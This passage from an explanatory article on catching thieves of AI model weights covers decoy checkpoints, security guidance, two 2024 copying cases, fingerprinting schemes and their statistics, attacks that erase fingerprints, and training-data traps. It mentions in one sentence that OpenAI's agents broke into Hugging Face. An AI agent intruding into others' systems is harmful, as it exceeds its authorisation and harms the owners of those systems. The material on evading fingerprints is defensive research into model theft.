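| A public model with further training | It performs worse than expected, or resembles the original | Some computing time |
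| The company's own older model | It performs worse than expected | The thief gets a real model |

A thief may be able to reject the first choice without running the model. Real weights mostly cluster around zero in a recognisable pattern, and a small sample would show whether the decoy's weights do too. The owner could imitate the pattern, but the model would still produce nonsense when run.

A public model that the owner has trained further seems the best compromise. It gives the thief little he couldn't have downloaded legally, and he needs time and suitable hardware to identify it. The owner could also train it to give unusual answers so that she would recognise it if the thief offered it to the public.

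### What published guidance recommends

RAND's 2024 report recommends decoys. It uses five security levels much like those in RAND's later report on algorithmic insights, and lists "placement of effective honeypots" at level 3, which is meant to defend against criminal groups and insiders. RAND adds that most employees shouldn't know about the decoys or be able to look up which ones are in use.

RAND also calls honeypots controversial and reports that many experts think they don't work. It interviewed 32 experts but doesn't say how many held this view or why. The doubts are reasonable when the attacker is an insider who knows where the weights are, or someone who copies them from computer memory. They are less convincing for an outsider who has to search for the weights, since the human and AI attackers in earlier tests often touched decoys while exploring.

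Some later advice does not include decoys. The deployment chapter of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six measures for protecting weights, all of which involve limiting access, storing weights on secure servers or encrypting them.

Anthropic has been more specific about its plans for decoys than most developers. Its page of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to install honeypots, "including fake model weights", and to make them realistic enough to trick attackers. The company described the plan as non-binding.

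In May 2025, Anthropic put into effect a stricter security standard that called for "laying traps for potential attackers". Anthropic's report on the change lists deception technology among its measures, but its only sentence on the subject mentions honeypots and not fake weights, so it doesn't show whether the company carried out that part of its plan. The standard also didn't cover attackers from state programs that specifically target the company, or insiders who can access the systems that process weights. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer describe the policy's requirements.

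No other leading developer seems to have said publicly that it uses decoy weights. OpenAI recommended honeytokens to other defenders after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it doesn't appear to have published anything about decoys for its own models. Companies have good reason to keep such details secret, so their silence is only weak evidence that they have no decoys. No one seems to have publicly reported catching a thief with a canary model or decoy checkpoint either.

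Companies could test decoy checkpoints without waiting for a theft. At level 4, RAND recommends that companies regularly try to steal their own weights, both by hand and with automated tools. A company could keep the decoys secret from the testers and record how many testers read a decoy before reaching the real weights. It would also need to record how much each tester knew at the start about where the weights were.

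## Recognising a stolen model by its answers

A thief who copies the real weights without touching a decoy can still reveal the theft by letting other people use the model. The owner can then ask it questions and look for answers that only her model would give. Two models that appeared in 2024 turned out to be copies of someone else's, though in both cases the evidence included more than the model's answers.

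### Llama3-V and miqu

On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model for images and text. According to Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*, the team claimed that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4V. Social media users soon found that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that some variables had new names, but both models used the same special symbols, which ModelBest had only recently defined. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the configuration files were also the same.

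ModelBest then pointed to its model's unadvertised ability to read characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). Llama3-V could read them too, and made the same mistakes. Koolearn (2024) quotes Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist, as calling the ability an "Easter egg" and an experimental feature. The researchers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and hadn't published the images.

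The shared mistakes, like meaningless settings in a copied training recipe, were better evidence of copying than the correct readings, which two good models could have reached separately. Because the images were unpublished, it was also hard to argue that both teams had learned from the same source. A developer could perhaps have gained the ability by training on MiniCPM's answers, but few people would have thought to ask it about bamboo slips, and the matching code pointed to a direct copy.

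South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that the two students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. They said they had mainly helped to promote Llama3-V and hadn't known about the earlier work, and they removed the model. MiniCPM's weights were already public, so the offence was copying without credit. It isn't clear whether ModelBest intended the bamboo slips as a mark.

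The other case began in January 2024, when a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on the forum 4chan. Users found that it often matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some suspected that Mistral had made it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. A quantised model stores its weights less precisely to save space.

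Mensch didn't explain what the watermark was or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. This would have been possible if each customer's copy had a different mark, as with marked copies of documents. But Mistral might have recognised its own weights directly, since anyone could download them. The case shows that at least one company was marking the models it lent out, but it doesn't show whether the mark worked.

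### How a model fingerprint works

An owner doesn't have to hope that her model has an obscure talent. She can give it a model fingerprint, a set of secret questions and answers, before anyone else receives a copy:

1. She chooses the questions, picks an unusual answer to each, and keeps the list secret.
2. She trains the model on these pairs until it gives the secret answers, usually mixing in ordinary examples so that it doesn't lose other abilities.
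3. When she suspects that a service is running her model, she sends it the questions as any customer could.
4. She counts the matching answers and claims the model as hers only if they reach a number that she fixed beforehand.

Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the secret answer to each of 10 questions. The probability of exactly m matches is C(10, m) × 0.01^m × 0.99^(10 − m). Summing this for m from 5 to 10 gives the chance of five or more matches, about 2 in 100 million, so five matches are very strong evidence. Two matches are much weaker evidence, because an unrelated model would produce two or more about 0.4% of the time. If an owner tested 1,000 unrelated services and accused every one with at least two matches, about four would be wrongly accused.

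The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that a chance match on one doesn't make a match on another more likely. If all ten questions have the same secret answer, for example, a model that tends to give that answer to strange questions could match all ten. If 1 in 10,000 unrelated models does this, the risk of a false accusation is at least 1 in 10,000, however many questions the owner asks.

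She also has to allow for the thief erasing fingerprints by training the model further. If each fingerprint has a 50% chance of being erased, a stolen model will give at least five of the ten secret answers only about 62% of the time. With 100 questions and a threshold of 15 matches, the chance of missing the stolen model and the chance of accusing an unrelated one are each below 1 in a trillion. More fingerprints therefore reduce both kinds of error, provided that the model can learn them without getting worse at other tasks.

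### Ten questions

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models with up to 13 billion weights to answer ten questions with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each question was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and other fragments, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The ten question-and-answer pairs and 50 ordinary examples were enough to train a model, and training the largest model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

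The researchers then trained the fingerprinted models further on five sets of ordinary instructions and conversations, as a dishonest user might, and counted the fingerprints that survived.

| Version | Can the owner test it through a public service? | Fingerprints that survived further training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra component that the owner keeps | No, she needs some of the suspect model's weights | 100% |
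| Plain jumbled question | Yes | 32–44% for ten models, 78% for the other |
| Jumbled question inside a conversation | Yes | 100% in 11 of 12 tests, 75% in the other |

According to the abstract, the method keeps a model's normal behaviour intact and the fingerprint persists. That describes the first version, which doesn't work against someone who hides the weights. Fingerprints made from plain jumbled questions often faded, and training the models on those questions greatly lowered their scores on standard tests. Putting the questions inside a conversation and training the model only on the answers did less damage and made the fingerprint last longer.

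After one kind of further training, though, a model with the conversational version gave the hedgehog answer to 36% of questions that only resembled the secret ones. Somebody who knew the general method might therefore find the answer without knowing any of the questions. A service could also notice strings of mixed Chinese and Japanese, because customers rarely send them.

### Thousands of questions

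Ordinary English questions attract less attention, but if the secret answer has nothing to do with the question, the model has to unlearn a sensible response, and its other answers get worse. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by choosing uncommon but reasonable answers.

These fingerprints are beginnings of sentences that the model has to continue. One begins "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The fingerprinted model continues with "as enzymes in the body", where most writers would go on with "in". To find such a continuation, the program ranks every possible next word by the probability that the original model gives it. It skips the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The words it picked had an average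 probability of 1.4%.

The results below are for 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The quality score is the average of six standard tests. To protect quality, the researchers mixed in text from the original model and repeatedly averaged the new weights with the old ones.

| Secret answer | Steps to protect quality | Quality score | Fingerprints that survived further training |
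|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | No | 43.5 | 40% |
| Random word | Yes | 55.8 | 9% |
| Uncommon but reasonable word | No | 58.0 | 97% |
| Uncommon but reasonable word | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The protective steps improved the model but made the fingerprints easier to erase, so an owner has to decide whether model quality or durable fingerprints matter more. She can also add more fingerprints to make up for the losses. Over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints, or more than 4,900, survived the same further training.

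The researchers put as many as 24,576 fingerprints into the model. They say in the abstract that this didn't degrade it, but in the body of the paper they report a small loss, with scores falling by about 5% in models from three families. That might be acceptable for a model given away free, but a company selling a leading model could be reluctant to accept it.

Thousands of fingerprints are useful partly because testing uses them up. The service's operator sees each question the owner sends and could block it in future or pass it on to other thieves. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that a fingerprint is worthless after one test. An owner who used ten at a time could make more than 2,400 checks with 24,576 fingerprints, as long as they all survived.

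The random draw also solves much of the independence problem. The program makes a separate draw from three words for each question, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 3 chance of producing the right word each time. If M is the number of questions, k the number of words in each draw and m the number of matches the owner requires, the chance of a false match is at most exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²). With 10 questions and a requirement of 6 matches, this limit is 24%, which is too high to be useful. With 100 questions and 60 matches, it's about 7 in 10 million.

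These limits allow for an unrelated model that always picks one of the three candidate words. Real unrelated models should match much less often. In the researchers' tests, most publicly available models without the fingerprints gave the secret answer a probability well under 10% on most questions. A comparison of 6 fingerprinted models with 14 others suggested that ten questions could separate the two groups fairly well.

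### Different fingerprints in different copies

As with marked documents, an owner who lends the model to several companies can trace a leak by putting different fingerprints in each copy. But companies that pool their copies can compare answers and refuse to answer any question where the copies disagree.

Nasery and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that even colluders' copies have some in common. If there are 2,048 fingerprints and each copy receives 24.3% of them, or about 500, any three copies will share about 29. Three colluders can't detect those 29 by comparing answers. An innocent company's copy would contain only about 7 of them, so the owner can tell it from the colluders' copies. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the method nearly always identified a colluder once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints.

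Larger groups are much harder to catch. In the researchers' worst-case formula, doubling the group from three to six multiplies the number of fingerprints needed by about 28,000. They think large groups are unlikely because each member's model has to process every question, so a group of six costs about six times as much to run as a single model. That seems reasonable for a business trying to save money, but a government might not care about the cost.

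### Convincing someone else

A list of matching answers is persuasive only if the owner chose the questions before she saw the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest company could send a competitor's model thousands of questions, pick out ten odd answers and present them as its own fingerprint.

One scheme, Chain & Hash, makes this harder by computing each secret answer from the question and a secret key, so the owner can't choose answers to suit the competitor's model. Nasery and colleagues say their random draws could work the same way. But a dishonest owner might still try many keys until one fits. If a scheme uses ten questions with 256 possible answers each and requires only two matches, an arbitrary key would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of fitting an innocent model. The owner can remove the suspicion that she did this by publishing a hash of the key and questions before she releases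 the model. She can reveal the originals later, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash.

Even a genuine match may not show theft, because the suspect might have a licence or might have built on an open model that contains the fingerprint. The owner needs records of who received which copy and on what terms.

### Attempts to suppress fingerprints

Further training by someone who knows nothing about the fingerprints is a mild test. Later in 2025, Nasery, Contente and colleagues ran a harsher one in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They tested ten schemes against an operator who knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions, and who wants to keep the model useful. The operator suppressed all the secret answers in eight of the schemes, including the scalable one, and 94% and 65% of them in the other two.

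The abstract describes this as bypassing all ten schemes completely, which is too strong for the last two. If 94% of answers fail to match, an owner who asks 100 questions still gets about six matches. With a 1% chance of a match on each question, an unrelated model would give six or more only about 1 time in 2,000. Six matches would justify an investigation, though they wouldn't be conclusive. Asking more questions wouldn't help with the other eight schemes.

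The tests also assumed that the operator had no other model of the same quality. A thief who had one could use it to reword the stolen model's answers, but would then have less reason to steal a model.

### A signal spread over many answers

Some designers have responded by spreading the signal over many ordinary answers rather than a few secret ones. One approach uses a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text determine which quarter of the model's vocabulary is "green", and the rest is "red". The owner trains the model to favour green words only on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French.

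Ordinary text should contain about 25% green words. Suppose the owner collects 400 words of French from a suspect service and finds 150 green words instead of the expected 100. If each word were independent, an unmarked model would produce that many about 2 times in 100 million. No single answer looks odd, and the owner can ask about anything as long as she asks in French.

This can make the model's French much worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which the fingerprint had seemed nearly harmless. As before, accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%. But on 500 pieces of creative writing in French, the average rating given by another language model fell from 7.8 to 3.7, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The earlier researchers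 missed this damage because the figure they had labelled "perplexity" was a different quantity.

A weaker watermark does less harm but is harder to detect. Hwang and colleagues point out that the original watermark had to be detectable in a single piece of text, whereas a model's owner can combine the answers to many questions. If the share of green words is 30% instead of 37.5%, the owner needs about 2,500 words instead of 400 for equally strong evidence, which is easy to collect. Their watermark also favours only green words that were already nearly as likely as the model's first choice, so it doesn't push the model towards strange words. Across several models, this gave better writing for the same chance of detection.

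Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put the signal in sentence structure. The owner picks a subject, such as school mathematics, and a private set of structures for the final sentence of an answer. For instance, one structure might present the result as something that a calculation gives, whatever the numbers and wording. Another model writes worked answers that end with these structures, and the owner trains her own model on them and an equal amount of ordinary material.

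To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 100 mathematics questions and has a language model judge how many answers end with one of the fingerprint structures. If more than 22 do, she claims the model as hers. A fingerprinted model ended 98 of its 100 answers this way, but none of its 500 answers to questions from five other test collections.

The researchers compared their scheme, PROSE, with five earlier ones by fingerprinting a model with 3 billion weights and training it further on four datasets.

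| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Recognised after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | A fixed answer to jumbled questions | 3 of 4 times |
| Scalable fingerprinting | Uncommon continuations of ordinary sentences | 0 of 4 |
| Chain & Hash | Answers computed with a secret key | 2 of 4 |
| CTCC | Answers that depend on earlier parts of a conversation | 4 of 4 |
| Watermark limited to one subject | A preference for green words | 1 of 4 |
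| PROSE | Sentence structures | 4 of 4 |

The result for scalable fingerprinting looks very different from the survival rates of 60% or more that its inventors reported. The two experiments used different models and counted success differently. Sun and colleagues also inserted every fingerprint with LoRA, a training method that needs less computation, and Xu and colleagues had found that fingerprints inserted this way are easier to erase. The comparison may therefore be unfair to some of the older schemes. PROSE also survived all the other changes in the study, such as removing half the weights or translating the answers into another language and back.

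The claim that PROSE has no false positives is much less secure, because it rests on three unmarked models. With no errors in three tests, the true error rate could still be as high as 63%. The threshold of 22 assumes that an unrelated model uses one of the structures in no more than about 3% of its answers. If another developer's model ended 30% of its mathematics answers that way, the owner would probably claim it by mistake. Asking more questions wouldn't correct the error, since the same tendency would affect every answer. She would have to test many unrelated models first, and repeat the tests as new ones came out.

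Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a thief who sees many of the owner's tests might work out some of the structures and train the model to avoid them. They haven't tested this attack.

### Marks in training data

The bamboo-slip characters exposed Llama3-V because ModelBest had trained its model on images that nobody else had. A developer can deliberately create the same kind of evidence by putting distinctive text in the training data. An author can also put such text in a document to find out whether someone trained a model on that document.

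The best-known marks of this kind are canary strings, long random codes placed in each file of a test for AI models so that developers can find the files and leave them out of their training data. Otherwise a model might score well because it has already seen the answers. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests published in 2022, has such a string. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it must have seen it somewhere. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities, so guessing it is practically impossible.

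The string can still mislead. People quote it in articles and online discussions, so a model that recites it may never have seen the tests. A developer who wanted to cheat could delete the string and keep the questions. Test material can also get into training data by accident. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that this had happened with parts of BIG-bench, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

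A model may have learned something from a string without being able to reproduce it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described a more sensitive test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings in the same format, plants one and keeps the rest private. Later she measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model wasn't trained on the planted string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable.

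Copyright traps apply this idea to books and articles. An author hides meaningless sentences in a work, perhaps in a part of a web page that readers don't see, and later checks whether a model assigns them a higher probability than similar sentences she never published. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) by adding traps to books in the training data of a new model with 1.3 billion weights.

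Traps repeated 100 times left no detectable trace. The best results came from traps of 100 tokens (about 75 words) repeated 1,000 times. Given one planted trap and one similar text that wasn't planted, the test identified the planted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One trap is weak evidence, but an owner can combine many. With 100 independent pairs, the test should be right about 75 times, and guessing would do that well only about 3 times in 10 million.

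However, a thousand copies of a 75-word passage come to 75,000 words. A publisher with a large website could hide that much text, but a researcher with one paper couldn't. Developers also routinely remove repeated passages from their training data. Shilov and colleagues later found that the copies don't have to be identical. In a test where they added the traps during a later stage of training, changing 4 tokens in every 100 lowered the success rate only from 90% to 87%. Larger models generally memorise more, so fewer repetitions might be enough for them.

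The owner also needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't reveal. If she can get it, a positive result shows that the text was in the training data but not how it got there, since someone else may have copied it to a public website.

An AI laboratory could put traps in its unpublished research notes, in case a competitor trains a model on them. It would have to repeat the traps many times, and staff might notice the repetitions, which would also clutter their searches. A competitor's researchers could also read the stolen notes and use the ideas without training a model on the text, so the traps would never reach a model.

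### When the thief keeps the model private

While the thief runs the model only in private, the owner can't query it, so even a perfect fingerprint is useless, as a mark in a document would be if the thief kept the document private. A model offered only to a few trusted customers isn't much easier to test. A beacon in the model file might at least alert the owner when the thief first loads it.

The thief may also use the stolen model to train a second one and release only that. Sun and colleagues simulated this by training new models on 1,000 answers from a fingerprinted model. None of the five earlier fingerprints passed to the new models in any of their seven tests. Once 5% of the answers came from mathematics questions, PROSE did pass to the new model, and 57 of that model's 100 test answers contained one of the structures.

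A fingerprint that passes on so easily helps catch more thieves, but it is weaker evidence of theft in each case. The developer of the second model may have stolen the weights, or he may have paid for access to the original service and trained on its answers, which might break the service's terms but isn't theft of the weights. He may even have collected the answers from public websites without knowing which model produced them.

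A thief can avoid this kind of detection by keeping both models private, so that the owner can't question them. A competitor could use stolen weights to write code for its own engineers or to study how the model was built, and an intelligence agency could use them to analyse documents.
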